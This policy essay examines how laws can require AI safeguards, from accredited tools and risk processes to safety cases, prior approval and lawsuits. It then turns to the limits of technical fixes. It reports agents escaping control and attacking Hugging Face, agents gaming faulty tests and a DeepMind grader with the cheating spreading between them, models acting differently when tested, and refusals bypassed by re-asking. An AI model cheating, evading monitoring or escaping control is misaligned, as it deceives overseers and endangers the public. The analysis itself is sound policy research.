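The wording of a legal duty partly determines how much engineering a regulator has to understand. An inspector can check in a day whether a company has installed a certain filter, but might need months to decide whether its safeguards are adequate. Legislators have five main options.

| What the law requires | What the regulator or court must be able to judge | What happens if it can't |
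|---|---|---|
| A particular technique | Whether the technique works and suits the product | Companies install something that does little, and have still complied |
| A particular result | Whether the company has achieved the result | Failures go unnoticed until they cause harm |
| A risk management process | Whether the company's own limits and methods are reasonable | Companies write the right documents and change little |
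| A safety case | Whether the argument and evidence hold up | Weak arguments pass, or sound ones fail |
| Adequate care, which a court judges after harm | What a careful company would have done | The result depends on whose experts the judge believes |

A legislature can add prior approval to any of the first four, so that a company may not train or release a model until an official agrees.

### Ordering a company to use a particular tool

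Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can order an online platform to use software that detects terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The order can cover public posts and, for CSEA content only, private messages. Parliament wrote this power for social media and search engines, not AI models, but it is a useful example because the software must be "accredited technology", meaning that Ofcom or a body it appoints has found that it meets minimum standards of accuracy. A government minister approves the standards on Ofcom's advice.

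Before ordering a platform to use a tool, Ofcom must commission an expert report, warn the platform and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate. It must consider the effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether a less intrusive measure would work. Ofcom will also assess technical feasibility in every case and consider cost, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026).

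The Act therefore has Ofcom judge a tool's accuracy once, but its suitability separately for each service. This is sensible because a filter's value depends so much on the service using it.

If no accurate tool exists for CSEA content, Ofcom can order a platform to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find one. A company can comply with this order without succeeding, so Ofcom has to judge whether a company that failed tried hard enough. Ofcom must also set steps and deadlines that reflect the company's size and the state of the technology, so it needs staff who know what a competent team could build in the time allowed.

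### How Britain set its accuracy standards

In December 2024 Ofcom proposed to accredit tools in two stages. It would first audit evidence from each tool's developer, then arrange independent tests of the tools that passed. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC wrote, estimated the first-year cost at £233,000 to £1.8 million for audits alone and £1.2 million to £9.3 million with independent testing. Testers would also need access to illegal images, which very few organisations may lawfully hold.

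Ofcom dropped mandatory independent testing when it gave its advice in May 2026 (MLex, *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools*, 2026). The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, almost three years after Parliament passed the Act. PUBLIC had estimated that setting up the accreditation scheme would take 6 to 14 months and that each accreditation could take another 4 to 9. By those estimates, if Ofcom started only when the standards came out, the first tool would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028.

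Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) shows how an audit can produce a score without measuring accuracy. Assessors give each of a developer's answers 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 for missing or misleading evidence. They convert the total into a score out of 100. The draft requires at least 80 for the section on performance measurements, 40 for each of the other sections, and 60 for each of four broader principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

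A tool can score 80 without being right 80% of the time. If the performance section had five questions, a developer could reach 80 with full marks on four and nothing on the fifth. The developer must report the tool's false-alarm rate, but the draft sets no maximum. One tool might wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 harmless images and another 1 in 100,000, and both could pass with good documentation. On a service that handles a billion harmless images a day, the first would produce a million false alarms daily and the second 10,000.

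The draft also requires an overall score of at least 60. This is redundant because the overall score is a weighted average of the scores for the four principles, each of which must already be at least 60.

Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation wanted every developer to use the same test data. Ofcom replied in *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) that it would still have "no straightforward way to know" whether developers had run the tests honestly. That is a strong argument for Ofcom to run the tests itself. Ofcom instead leaves open the possibility of independent compatibility tests when it considers an order against a particular platform. Those tests would have to check much of what the accuracy standards do not.

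### Requiring a result

A legislature can state what a safeguard must achieve without choosing the tool. For example, the EU's rule on marking AI-made content requires marks that software can detect but lets the company choose the method. The company can then switch to a better method without waiting for the law to change.

As with licensed private regulators, this works much better for common harms, such as bank fraud, than for rare disasters, which even a careless developer may not cause for years.

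Legislators can require a test result instead. Suppose a law requires chatbots to refuse 99% of a public list of 1,000 dangerous requests. A developer could train its model on the list and score 99%, even if the model refused only 60% of new requests. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep its requests secret, replace them often and run the test itself. It would also need to know that the test result has some connection to the harm, which is the hardest part for most dangers from frontier models.

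### Requiring a process

The EU's approach to frontier models relies mainly on process. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must identify and analyse the systemic risks from a model, then decide whether those risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the companies must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They must go through this process at least before putting the model on the market.

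The Code's central standard is that systemic risks must be "acceptable", but each company writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the company's models have not yet reached. Companies must also leave a safety margin for abilities that their tests missed and for ways around their safeguards. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

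A second standard limits this freedom. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. So a developer would find it hard to justify a weak filter if its competitors had a much better one. But if every developer's sandbox is insecure, a company can match the best of them and still be unsafe, so the regulator needs both standards.

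The EU's AI Office can enforce these requirements only if it knows what the leading developers do and can recognise an unreasonable limit. Signatories must give it unredacted access to their safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them, so it can compare companies' methods. A regulator without the expertise to do this could check only whether each document had the required headings.

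Following the Code also isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the AI Act. The Commission could still object if a company completed every step but reached an indefensible conclusion. This rule leaves companies less certain that they have complied, but makes it harder for them to defend themselves by pointing to their paperwork.

### Lighter process laws in California and New York

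Under California's SB 53, the regulator has less to judge. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The largest frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, having agreed with legislators to amend it to follow California's law more closely. At the time of signing, its start date was 1 January 2027. Quartz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited both laws as early templates.

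Under SB 53, California's attorney general can compare what a company did with what it published, and doesn't have to decide whether the plan was good enough. A generalist lawyer can do much of this work. But the law doesn't require the remaining risk to be acceptable so, as with Illinois's audits, a company can comply with the law by following a weak plan.

These laws may not keep their present form. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override some state AI laws.

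### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is a company's argument, set out in one place, that its safeguards are adequate. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. An operator can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case. The law doesn't have to list every pump and valve, but inspectors must understand the installation well enough to find what the operator left out of the case.

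AI regulators would have a harder job. Engineers have decades of records on how pumps and valves fail, whereas an AI developer's case may depend on how many people want to misuse its model or on whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Officials who can't assess such claims might accept any case that looks thorough, or reject every case for fear of being blamed for an accident.

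The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give much of this judgement to private firms. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, licensed assessors would judge whether a very large developer's published framework was adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This goes beyond SB 53, because an assessor could find a company's plan inadequate even if the company had followed it perfectly.

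The main risk raised in the newsletter is a shortage of assessors. If only a few firms qualify and each appointment takes months, the queue could amount to a ban. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Government Accountability Office to review the market for assessors every year, but a review can only report a shortage, not fix it.

### Prior approval and the charge of regulatory capture

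On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for US legislation that would let the government stop a model before its release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- Developers would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or independent organisations would test models, and the government could block those it found unsafe.
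- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that the power to block would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release, subject to a defined administrative process. This would close a gap in rules that apply only once a product is on sale. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. But a regulator that decides before training starts has no finished model to test, so it would depend on forecasts of the model's abilities, and those forecasts are still poor.

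The best-known opponent is David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. In August, he compared an earlier plan for approval before release to a "DMV for AI", referring to the US offices where people queue for driving licences. He argued that the delays would let China win and that the scheme would become "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Axios reports that he made the same charge against the November plan.

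The concern about queues is reasonable. A team that needs 60 days to test a model can finish about six a year. If developers submit ten in the first year, four will still be waiting at the end of it, and the next applicant will wait about eight months for its test to begin. More testers would solve this, so a law that requires approval without paying for them would deserve much of Sacks's criticism.

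The risk of regulatory capture depends partly on whom the rule covers. A costly approval process protects established companies if every newcomer has to go through it. The FRONTIER Act limits its most demanding duties to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Thresholds like these would place the burden mostly on the companies that Sacks accuses of wanting the rules.

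The choice of evaluators is a more serious problem. Hot Air argues that the organisations likely to do the testing have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Amodei's plan would be much easier to defend if the regulator chose the evaluators, as under the levy scheme for auditors.

Sacks also objects that approval could replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that the threat of lawsuits already gives OpenAI and Anthropic good reason to slow down by themselves. Approval need not replace liability. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that a draft bill the company circulated earlier would preserve states'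 common law on liability. Congress could also state that approval is no defence in court.

Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban would avoid arguments about whether a safeguard is adequate, but someone would still have to test whether a model was too powerful.

### Leaving the question to the courts

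California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

California's two main claims against OpenAI don't depend on a detailed AI rule. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large, and that it broke California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

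The fraud allegation is the easier one for a court to judge because, as in an FTC deception case, a judge can compare OpenAI's promises with its records. Bonta's office says that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. METR's finding that OpenAI had not run its reasoning monitors on the July evaluation could be relevant evidence.

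To decide whether the safeguards themselves were adequate, the court would need some idea of what a careful developer would have done in July 2026. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If so, OpenAI's conduct looks more ordinary, but a whole industry can be careless. The state could point to easy precautions that OpenAI already had and didn't use, which would be stronger evidence than a comparison with competitors.

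The state also has to get the evidence. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and heavily redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during tests but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has been transparent and published detailed reports. No court has tested the allegations yet.

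Lawsuits are useful when the law has no specific rule, and the threat of being sued may make developers more careful. They are a poor main defence against a catastrophe, because the harm comes first and could exceed what the company can pay. If California wins, the judge may have to write or approve a list of safeguards, and would then face the same choices as a legislature, but with fewer technical staff.

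### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is uncertain, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. In the earlier worked example, the risk with strong safeguards could be anywhere from 0.002 to 20 incidents a year, against a limit of 0.5, so neither the regulator nor the developer can prove which side of the limit it falls on. The product therefore stays on sale if the regulator must prove that the risk is above the limit, and stays off the market if the developer must prove that it is below.

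Under the Online Safety Act, a tool's developer must show that the tool is accurate, and Ofcom must justify making a platform use it. The platform has a harder task when Ofcom only wants information. On 30 October 2026, a court dismissed challenges by Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok to Ofcom's demands for information. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that the companies complained of heavy costs but didn't show how much the demands added to the cost of their existing duties.

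Under the EU Code, a company must justify its own finding that the risks are acceptable. Safety cases also put this burden on the company, and it is heaviest when the company can't proceed until the regulator agrees. In California's lawsuit, by contrast, the state has to prove its claims.

Small changes in a bill can shift the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's earlier draft, the US Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a model, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. Amodei's November outline would let the government block a model through an administrative process, but a bill would still have to specify whether the developer must prove safety or the government must prove danger. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower emergency power, under which the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent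 catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That would be a high standard for the government to meet with evidence from current tests.

There is a good case for making developers of the most dangerous models prove that their safeguards are suitable, because they hold the logs, know which tests failed and can pay for more tests. For ordinary products, the government should usually have to show a problem first. Otherwise, a small company could have to withdraw its product because nobody has invented a test that would show its safeguards are suitable.

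### Rules that go out of date

A rule that names a technique can keep it in use after something better appears. An order under the Online Safety Act can require the use of an accredited tool for up to 36 months. At the pace METR estimates, the tasks that AI models can complete would become about 1,000 times longer in that time. A detector that worked against the fakes or evasion methods in use at the start could be useless long before the order ended.

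The Act partly protects against this. Ofcom can change or cancel an order at any time. Before an order expires, Ofcom must review how effectively the platform has used the tool. It can then issue a new order with different requirements without commissioning another expert report.

Software updates are harder to handle. PUBLIC suggested that Ofcom could accredit a specific version of a tool and require new accreditation after any significant update. If reaccreditation took 4 to 9 months, a platform might have to keep running a version with a known weakness while Ofcom examined the fix. If Ofcom accepted every update automatically, a developer could make a tool worse and keep its accreditation. Ofcom has not yet decided how updates will affect accreditation. A fair compromise would be to allow urgent fixes immediately and test them afterwards.

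Process rules adapt more easily. Signatories of the EU Code must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or a new ability undermines them. The Code also recognises alternative methods that are at least as safe and more efficient. But a developer can't be sure in advance what the rules will require as the state of the art changes, and a regulator that falls behind won't know that the state of the art has changed.

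Legislators can combine the approaches by putting the goal in the law and the technical details in a document that the regulator can revise. Britain did this with its accuracy standards but waited almost three years for the first version. A law for frontier models could set a deadline for the first standards and require a basic safety case until they are ready. It could also make the requirement to use each technique expire after a year unless the regulator has tested the technique again.

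## Where do technical measures fall short?

A technique can pass a new test every year and still leave much of a risk in place. The harm may depend on something outside the AI system, or the people the technique stops may switch to another system. A good test result may also depend on a judgement that nobody outside the company has examined.

### Harm depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers can't prevent misuse by working on the model alone. In their view, whether an answer does harm often depends on what the user does with it, which the model usually can't see. Developers must therefore either make the model refuse many harmless requests or let it help with some harmful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

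Phishing is a clear example of where measures built into a model fall short. A criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and a link, and the model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses can block the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

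The argument is weakest in its claim that a model has too little context to detect misuse. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions. For example, AI-made sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user does with them, so a model should always refuse to produce them. Monitoring an account over time also reveals much more than checking a single email. Today's agents often have more context than the chatbots of 2024. An agent that builds a fake login page and then writes the email linking to it has access to most of the evidence of fraud, although a careful criminal could give the two jobs to different agents.

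*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that engineers working on fairness often consider only a program's inputs and outputs and leave out the people around it, a simplification called abstraction. Some American courts, for example, use software to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear for a hearing. The software's maker might guarantee that racial disparities in the scores stay below a certain limit. But judges don't always follow the scores, and if they depart from them more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds for decisions about who stays in jail.

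### Cheating that spreads between agents

Context can also change how an agent behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that labelled each teammate's work as accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record showed that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

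Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Google DeepMind saw a cheat spread through a group of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The agents had correctly solved 37 problems in about an hour when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes the trick spread through their shared library, and the group used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

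A regulator that tested Vaid's agents one at a time would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and could have approved a system in which nearly every agent might cheat when working together. The model's weights were the same in both cases. Lone agents also cheated more when Vaid added a sentence to their instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so a low rate measured without it would have been misleading.

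The study also gives some support for improving the models themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its training may explain this, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Changes to the system around the agents helped too. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before the work is accepted. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model and a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them used programming problems, so the rates could be very different elsewhere. Agents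 therefore need to be tested in the teams and with the instructions that a deployer will use.

### Blocked users can switch to another model

A filter does little to reduce misuse if the people it stops download an open-weight model instead. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, as AISI found in July 2026, strict filters on closed models might mostly inconvenience honest users.

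AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

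The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Price was no obstacle either. A full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Other estimates of the gap vary with the tests used. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes that estimate for the newer GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* looks at a wider range of abilities and finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so a regulator should give more weight to the private ones.

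Even a four-month gap has some value, because a person who switches to an open-weight model gets a less capable one. In July 2026, a joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks. A filter is therefore much more useful for blocking abilities that no open-weight model has yet than for blocking help that one can already give.

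Developers of open-weight models can also limit dangerous abilities. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The reduction is modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. But Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability, and China has proposed a ban on exporting some AI tools that generate malicious software. If other developers and governments took similar steps, criminals would have fewer alternatives.

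Narayanan and Kapoor recommend comparing releases by marginal risk, the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing tools. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. Models have since become much better at hacking, so the assessment for software flaws needs to be redone. A regulator would have to assess marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse and update the assessments as new models appear.

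### A good result can give false assurance

In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung (2025) examine who decides whether a measure is good enough. The Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to be "acceptable". The system's provider makes that judgement, but the people who would suffer the harm might disagree. Most providers can also certify their own systems, and the authorities normally investigate only if they have reason to suspect a problem. The public could then mistake a company's own declaration for an independent check.

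Evidence from toy safety suggests that self-certification can fail. Smuha and Yeung cite a study comparing the EU, where makers certify most toys themselves, with the US, which requires independent testing. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. But recalls also depend on how thoroughly inspectors check and how strict the rules are.

Independent certification can fail too. About 40,000 women in France received breast implants from the company PIP that contained industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required. A reputable German certifier had approved the implants. It had to audit PIP's quality management system but did not have to inspect the implants.

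The PIP case is a strong argument against relying on paperwork, but it supports technical testing, because a laboratory could have found the wrong silicone by examining the implants. An AI regulator can avoid the same mistake by testing the product as well as reading the company's safety documents. The law can also have a legislature or regulator set the limit on acceptable risk, instead of the company.

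Smuha and Yeung doubt that engineers can ever turn fundamental rights into general standards with numerical measures, because whether someone has violated a right depends on the details of the case. Unlike the amount of a chemical in a river, the fairness of an asylum refusal can't be measured with an instrument. The committees that would write these standards also consist mainly of engineers and computer scientists, few of whom have experience in human rights law.

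A number can make matters worse if people stop asking questions once they have it. Selbst and colleagues warn that designers may consider a system fair because it includes a mathematical measure of fairness, and that judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. An official who approves such a system should therefore state what the test did not cover, including the decisions people make after the software produces its output.

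### When does a technical fix work?

In the journal *Nature* in 2008, the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for recognising problems that technology can solve. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution.
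2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine deals with almost all the important variables in preventing a disease, its benefits are hard to dispute, and researchers have been improving the same basic technology for more than two centuries. No method of teaching reading has had comparable success, despite much research. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules as a screening step in a wider process of choosing technologies and policies. A regulator could do the same.

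A filter against biological misuse is suitable if the problem is defined narrowly, as a novice getting dangerous help from one chatbot. Blocking the answer acts directly on the cause. Testers can measure how much work it takes to get past the filter and how many harmless requests it blocks, and few people would object to the goal. Developers also have a working technology, and AISI's tests of biological safeguards showed that they have already improved it.

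The same filter fails as a measure against bioterrorism in general. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, grow a pathogen in a laboratory without becoming infected, and spread it. Narayanan and Kapoor call these the hard parts. The filter may deny the attacker some useful advice about them, but other sources of advice remain, and nobody can count the attacks it prevents. A regulator could reasonably approve the filter for the chatbot while telling the public that preventing an attack depends mostly on other measures.

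A bias test of a hiring program can miss signs of discrimination that arise when managers make the final choice. A common test, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, flags possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Suppose a program selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women for interviews. The ratio is 84%, so the program passes. If managers then hire 20 of the men and 12 of the women, the ratio for the whole process is 60%, but a test of the program alone would not show this.

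There is also no agreement on what a bias test should measure. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 20 of 100 in another are qualified, and the program selects exactly those applicants. It makes no errors in either group, which satisfies one definition of fairness. But the second group's selection rate is only 40% of the first group's, so the program fails the 80% rule. To pass, it would have to select 20 unqualified applicants from the second group or reject 25 qualified ones from the first. Selbst and colleagues argue that mathematics can't settle such a conflict. Someone would also have to ask whether the employer's definition of "qualified" was fair.

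US law accounts for some of this difficulty. A result below 80% is only a first step. The employer can then argue that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can try to show that the employer refused an equally effective but less discriminatory method. These questions can't be settled with better statistics, so bias testing, like teaching children to read, has no technical core that researchers could improve until the problem was solved. A bad score is still a good reason to investigate an employer, but a good score is only weak evidence that the employer hires fairly.

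### The case for partial fixes

A regulator should not reject a useful measure because it leaves the deeper problem unsolved. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* notes that Alvin Weinberg defended quick technical fixes in 1967 as a way to relieve urgent problems while people developed more complete solutions. Vaccines succeeded in the United States without anyone first reforming the health care system. Seat belts protect people without making them better drivers, although many countries had to pass laws before most people wore them.

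Some AI safeguards also reduce harm without addressing its cause. Cutting an agent off from the internet limits the damage it can do even if nobody knows how to make it trustworthy. Encrypting a model's weights makes them harder to steal, even if hackers are just as willing to try. If governments waited until they understood why models misbehave or why people commit crimes, they would give up protection that is available now.

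Safeguards against misuse need continued upkeep because criminals study filters and share ways around them. A person can find a new jailbreak in an afternoon and post it online.

### Defences outside the AI system

Bengio and colleagues describe society's ability to resist, recover from and adapt to harm as the last layer of defence. This layer can still help when someone has defeated a model's safeguards or used a model that never had any.

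Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a protected chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also happens near the point where a plan becomes physical, when there is more evidence of what the person intends. But an attacker may find a supplier that doesn't screen, or disguise the order with help from an agent, as in SecureBio's benchmark. Screening therefore needs its own tests, and works best if every supplier has to do it.

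Software patching removes the flaw that an attacker would use, so it protects against human hackers as well as every AI model. Its weakness is the time between writing a fix and installing it, because an attacker can study a published fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates. Software makers therefore now need to deliver fixes very soon after publishing them.

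Liability can give companies a reason to prevent even harms that inspectors have not anticipated. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "least cost avoider" principle, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. For phishing, that might be an email provider, while for a poorly contained agent it would usually be the company running it. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, whether open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would cover a cloud company that offers an open-weight model to customers, but not a criminal who runs one at home.

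Incident reporting helps other organisations prepare for failures that tests missed. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but reports of near-misses are useful too. If OpenAI had promptly shared the warning signs its staff saw in late May 2026, AISI would have had about two months to reconsider its own agents' internet access before those agents misused it in July. Reporting still depends on someone noticing the problem and understanding that it matters.

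All these defences cost money, and much of the cost falls on people who didn't build the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should bear some of it because they profit from their models, but in 2024 they saw no legal tool that would make developers pay. A government could at least count these costs when it judges whether a developer's cheaper safeguard is good enough.

### What a few months can buy

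Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so defenders have some time to prepare for each new ability. They might need it, judging by AISI's latest hacking test, which used a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

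The result doesn't mean these models can break into any well-defended company. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and the network had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to the attack. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up and told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended using red-teaming in this way, to give early warning to the people who run defences outside the model.

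GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one that can hack as well as Astra will arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This forecast is uncertain. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026.

An example with invented figures shows what defenders could do in that time. Suppose a security fix is available and, each month, 30% of the organisations that still need it install it. After four months, 24% of the original group remain exposed (0.7⁴), and after seven months, 8% do (0.7⁷), so three extra months would cut the number of exposed organisations by about two thirds. Those left would probably include some of the hardest to protect, such as hospitals with old equipment that they can't easily update. The calculation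 also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, so defenders need early access to the strongest models to look for them.

A few months' warning is much less useful when the defence doesn't exist yet. Britain's accuracy standards for detection tools, for example, took almost three years. If a government starts writing rules on DNA screening or incident reports only when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, people will probably be able to download a model with that ability long before the rules take effect.
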